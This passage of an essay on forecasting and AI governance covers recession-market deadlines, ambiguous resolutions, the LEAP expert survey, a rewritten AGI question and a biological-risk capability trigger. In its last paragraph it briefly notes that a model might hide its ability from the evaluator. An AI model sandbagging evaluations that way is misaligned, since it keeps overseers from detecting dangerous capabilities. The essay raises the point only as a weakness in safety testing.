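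Part of m comes from the resolution deadline. Accrue's *US recession in 2025?* reproduces the rules of a Polymarket contract that would pay if the NBER announced by 31 December 2025 that a recession had occurred that year, or if GDP fell for two consecutive quarters. The NBER has never announced a recession less than three months after its first month, so a recession that began in November had almost no chance of counting through an NBER announcement.

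The record of the NBER committee that dates US recessions shows why a later deadline helps. Suppose a recession is equally likely to begin in any month, and the committee's delay in announcing it is equally likely to match any of its six delays since 1980. Of the 72 combinations of month and delay, only 34 lead to an announcement by the end of the year in which the recession began.

| Last day for the announcement | Recessions beginning that year that would count |
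|---|---|
| 31 December | 47% |
| 31 January | 56% |
| 30 June | 89% |
| 31 December of the next year | 100% |

Polymarket's later contract allows the announcement to come as late as the first GDP estimate for the final quarter, which is roughly the January deadline in the table. Struct's *US recession by end of 2026* reproduces the contract.

A lag between a milestone and its recognition matters most for short-term questions. A seven-month lag removes more than half of the period in which a milestone can occur and still count for a one-year question, but only about 6 percent for a ten-year one. The lag could be far longer for AGI. If informed observers need three years to agree that AGI has arrived, a question that requires their agreement by the end of 2030 can resolve yes only if AGI arrives by the end of 2027.

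Econbrowser's *“Recession” Odds* (April 2025) pointed out that Polymarket and Kalshi gave very similar odds of a recession in 2025, although Kalshi paid only on two falling quarters and Polymarket also paid if the NBER declared a recession. At equal prices, a trader could buy "yes" on Polymarket and "no" on Kalshi for a total of one dollar and get at least a dollar back, or two dollars if the NBER declared a recession without two falling quarters. The post raised the question of whether traders understood the difference. Some probably didn't, but Polymarket's extra condition was also worth very little because the NBER had to make its declaration by the year-end deadline.

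### Does a little ambiguity matter?

That trade is safe only if both sites interpret the same events in the same way. After Venezuela's 2024 election, according to the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024), Polymarket settled on the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, while Metaculus settled on Maduro. Manifold had avoided the problem by specifying that the winner was whoever the electoral council declared.

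One commenter doubted that disputed resolutions matter much. If about 5 percent of markets end in dispute, the commenter argued, traders can allow for that in the price, and someone with money in 10,000 markets will win about as many of the 500 disputed resolutions as they lose. Another commenter thought 5 percent was too high an estimate, since Polymarket had more than 1,000 markets and perhaps three to ten ambiguous resolutions a year.

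The post's author replied with an imaginary security that has a 95 percent chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5 percent chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. If the security's price drops by a tenth, nobody can tell whether the cause is trouble at Google or the chief executive's hair loss. The author also argued that ambiguity occurs mostly in controversial events, where a trustworthy forecast would be most valuable. When a market resolves cleanly, other sources usually agree on the answer anyway.

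The share of ambiguous questions is probably much higher than 5 percent for AI. One forecasting participant guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift the participant's own forecast by more than 10 percent. For instance, most benchmark questions didn't specify whether a model could search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. The participant thought it would be easy to halve these rates but hard to get them down to 5 percent.

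These are one person's guesses from 2024, but they fit the trouble that AGI questions have had since. The critics of ambiguity have the better case on AI questions, because luck evens out for a trader with thousands of small bets but not for somebody planning around a single forecast of AGI.

### Remedies for forecasting questions

One remedy is to ask separately when a milestone will occur and when people will recognize it. Existing markets already do this by accident. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after. Those figures cover different periods, so nobody can subtract one from the other. If the deadlines matched, the gap would be informative. For example, if forecasters gave 60 percent for AGI by 2030 and 40 percent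 for recognition by 2030, and mistaken recognition was unlikely, they would expect about a third of real cases to be unrecognized at the deadline. This approach requires a second question with its own forecasters, and only the recognition question becomes easy to resolve. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI*, which had 107 forecasters, resolved no, but a matching question about whether AGI existed would still have needed a judge.

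A grace period keeps a question open beyond the period it covers, which leaves time to recognize the event and backdate it to the right year. Manifold's *Will the NBER Announce the US is in recession during 2025* (2025) gave the committee until 30 June 2026. Its creator also opened a version with a year-end deadline, and conceded that the year-end version didn't "meaningfully allow" for a recession starting in mid-December (Manifold). The extra six months tie up traders' money, and somebody has to choose the length in advance, which is hard for AGI because there is no record of past lags. Backdating also complicates scoring. An early policy draft by Metaculus, now obsolete, generally awarded points only up to the event, so that nobody could collect them once the outcome was plain. If observers in 2029 backdated AGI to 2026, that rule would discard three years of forecasts by people who didn't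 know it had arrived.

Adjudicators can also settle an unclear case at a percentage. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that a verdict such as "75% YES" is often fairer than annulling a market, which takes back profits from traders who had already cashed out. Annulment can also bias the price. If a milestone has a 50 percent chance, and the creator annuls half the cases in which it doesn't occur because people argue over borderline systems, two-thirds of the markets that pay out will resolve yes. Traders should then pay 67 cents for a YES share, even though the milestone has only a 50 percent chance. Settling at a percentage avoids this bias, but people who can't agree on yes or no may not agree on a percentage either. Adopting the last market price gives a rich trader a reason to hold that price down. The result can also look strange, as when Manifold's *Will the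 US enter a recession by first half of 2025?* settled at 16 percent.

Several indicators can give forecasters results long before anybody settles an AGI question. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to ask how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best model could then manage 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Forecasters who had expected slow progress could learn from that result within weeks.

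LEAP's other indicators include the share of new hires at large technology companies who have at most a year's experience. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find the people who are most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). Another indicator, the share of US work hours that AI assists, relies on a St. Louis Fed study, and if that isn't available, a panel appointed by the institute can pick a similar one (Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*). A set of indicators takes more work to maintain than one question, though, and it doesn't produce a date for AGI unless somebody decides how much each indicator counts. Skill at predicting junior hiring also may not carry over to predicting AGI.

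### Forecasting a panel's verdict

LEAP also asks forecasters what its own panelists will say. In the spring survey, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047. The survey closed in May, before Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so both years may already be outdated. Both also include the time the panel would take to be convinced that AGI exists.

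A panel's vote can settle a vague question, but forecasts of the vote are easy to misread. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. On average, experts expected 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid", and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, objected that a share of the vote isn't a probability. A candidate who is expected to win 55 percent of the vote may have an 80 percent chance of winning.

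Even a question about the panel's majority verdict would not have produced the experts' own probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal gives the example of someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. They expect the panel to recognize rapid progress 90 percent of the time when it happens, and to see it by mistake 20 percent of the time when progress is slower. They should then put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36 percent, which the formula above gives with m at 0.1 and f at 0.2.

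The vote share is harder still to forecast. If 49 of 57 panelists would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 11 would in a slower one, the best forecast is about 35 percent under a scoring rule that squares errors and about 20 percent under one that doesn't square them. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the method, because researchers can count the panel's votes in 2030 but can't score an expert's private opinion about whether progress was "rapid". The institute also trusts the whole panel more than any one member. These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but not to ask about it alone. titotal suggests asking for the expert's own probability, then the chance of each panel verdict, then how many colleagues would agree if the expert turned out to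 be right. This takes respondents longer, but it lets researchers separate their views on AI from their views on the panel.

### Paying for the test

A sponsor can also set money aside to run the required test. The final session of the Kurzweil and Kapor bet is the closest example of a guaranteed test. Metaculus limits the staff time it spends on each question, so the money to run a test for one of its questions would have to come from outside.

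Some tests need little funding. Astra's Portal run cost less than $600, so a prize of a few thousand dollars might well have settled the Atari condition in the weakly general AI question. A two-hour Turing test with expert judges, or the assembly of a model car, would cost far more. A funder also can't make a company provide access to an unreleased model, and a test that seemed demanding when it was funded may be trivial or irrelevant by the time someone runs it.

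### Remedies for triggers

A trigger has to fire early enough for safeguards to be ready before an ability becomes dangerous, so whoever writes it should estimate how much the ability could grow in the meantime. At the invented company, 236 days passed between the end of training and the start of the safeguards. An ability that doubles every three months grows about sixfold in that time, so the trigger would have to be set at a sixth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every 14 months, two-thirds of that level would be low enough. Google's alert thresholds use a margin of this kind. A wide margin means paying for safeguards early, and sometimes for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. It also requires a scale that can show when an ability has reached a sixth of the dangerous level, and testers don't have one for help with biological weapons.

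A provisional declaration limits the harm from a false alarm by lapsing unless somebody confirms it. The written rules of the Manifold recession market that settled at 16 percent were similar. Its creator could settle it provisionally on the government's first GDP estimate, but the third estimate would decide. A board may be more willing to make a declaration if it knows that a mistaken one will expire. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a third estimate regardless of the first, whereas an AI company often controls the tests that would confirm a danger. If safeguards lapsed after 90 days, a company that disliked them could outlast them by testing slowly. It is safer to let them lapse only when a completed test comes back negative, even though some false alarms will then last longer.

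Regular review, like the yearly advice that California's legislature gets on SB 53, keeps a proxy close to what it is meant to measure. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute threshold that was right in January is six times too high by the next January. Reviews every six months would reduce the largest error to about 2.4 times. The bigger weakness is that the legislature can ignore the advice. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically unless legislators voted to keep it, but this would make it harder for developers to plan and would bring smaller developers under the rule over time. No schedule would help much if compute stopped being a guide to danger altogether.

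The most promising arrangement pairs a fast alarm with a slower, definitive finding. OpenAI did this in effect with Astra, when it restricted the model in August and confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. The alarm can trigger small, reversible steps, which make sense even at a low probability, and the finding can trigger larger ones. This requires two sets of tests and people to run both. It also fails if everybody waits for the finding, as donors did in Somalia, so the plan has to require some action on the alarm alone.

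### An AGI question, rewritten

Kalshi's market *When will any company achieve AGI?*, which Solflare lists, needs a title that matches its rules. It can keep its announcement rule if it is renamed "When will a company say it has achieved AGI?" and requires the company to make the statement in writing and in its own name. That requirement would exclude personal opinions like Brockman's about Astra.

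The achievement needs a question of its own, which might read:

> When did customers first have access to an AI system that does most office work as well as professionals do? Before this question opens, its sponsor gives $1 million to an independent testing body. Each January from 2028 to 2031, the body randomly picks 20 occupations that people do mainly at a computer. It buys 20 recently completed tasks from professionals in each occupation, including at least four that took a week or longer, and divides all 400 into two secret sets of 200. The body tests the two systems on sale that the adjudicators consider most capable. A system may search the web and use any software its customers can buy. It gets one attempt at each task, without human help, at no more than five times the professional's fee. Three other professionals compare its work with the original without knowing which is which.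 The system passes a task if at least two of them find its work as good or better, and it qualifies if it passes at least 160 tasks in each set. The answer is the month in which the qualifying system went on sale. If the developer still offers older versions, the body tests those too, and the earliest one that qualifies sets the date. The question covers systems on sale by 31 December 2030 and allows until 31 December 2031 for results and disputes. If no system qualifies, the answer is "not by the end of 2030". If the body runs no tests, the adjudicators annul the question. Five adjudicators, named in the question along with three substitutes, settle disputes by majority and publish their reasons. They may not work for an AI company, own shares in one or bet on this question.

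If each comparison takes an hour and an hour of judging costs $100, judging two systems on one set would cost $120,000 each January. That would leave about half the money for buying tasks and running the second set.

The fixed sample also makes part of m and f measurable. A system that can really do 75 percent of such tasks would pass a single set by luck about 6 percent of the time. Over eight attempts, the chance of at least one mistaken pass is 39 percent. Requiring a system to pass both sets cuts that chance to about 3 percent, but a system that can do 85 percent of the tasks would then fail at least one set about 4 percent of the time.

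This question still has several weaknesses. The 80 percent figure is a convention, and people who think AGI requires scientific originality or a body will reject the answer. Judges may recognize an AI system's style. A developer can prohibit the tests in its terms of service. It can also withdraw older versions, which would make the recorded date too late. The question also doesn't cover unreleased models, so AGI could exist inside a laboratory for a year before the recorded date.

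### A capability trigger, rewritten

The invented company's rule about real help with a biological weapon doesn't specify how much help counts or when anyone has to check. A fuller version might read:

> A model has reached the dangerous level if novices using it complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory exercise as novices using only the tools of 2021. An outside evaluator tests every model when training ends, and during training each time the compute used has doubled. The company provides a version that doesn't refuse requests, along with its best supporting software. If the evaluator puts the chance that the model has reached the dangerous level at 5 percent or more, the company limits access within 24 hours to staff who are testing the model or building its safeguards. It may not release the model or use it for other work until the safeguards are live. Within 90 days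 of that estimate, the evaluator completes a trial with volunteers and publishes a verdict of "reached", "not reached" or "undecided". Only "not reached" lifts the restrictions. If the verdict is "undecided" or the trial is late, the restrictions continue and the company pays for another trial. If the verdict is "reached", the evaluator also tests saved versions of the model and records the earliest one that had reached the dangerous level. Every six months, the evaluator replaces any test on which models score too high to tell them apart. The company may tighten these rules at any time, but it may not loosen them for a model already in training.

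In the invented case, the quick tests on 24 March would have set off the alarm, and the company would have restricted the model by the next day. Tests during training might have prevented even those two weeks of general use. The verdict would have been due on 22 June, almost six weeks before the original board accepted its results.

The 5 percent is still somebody's judgment, and no one can check it against a record of past cases. A model might hide its ability from the evaluator. The harmless exercise might be easier or harder than building a real weapon, and that difference would affect every verdict. A thief could copy the model while only testers are using it. Above all, the company could abandon the whole rule when a competitor gets ahead, unless a law or a contract prevents it.
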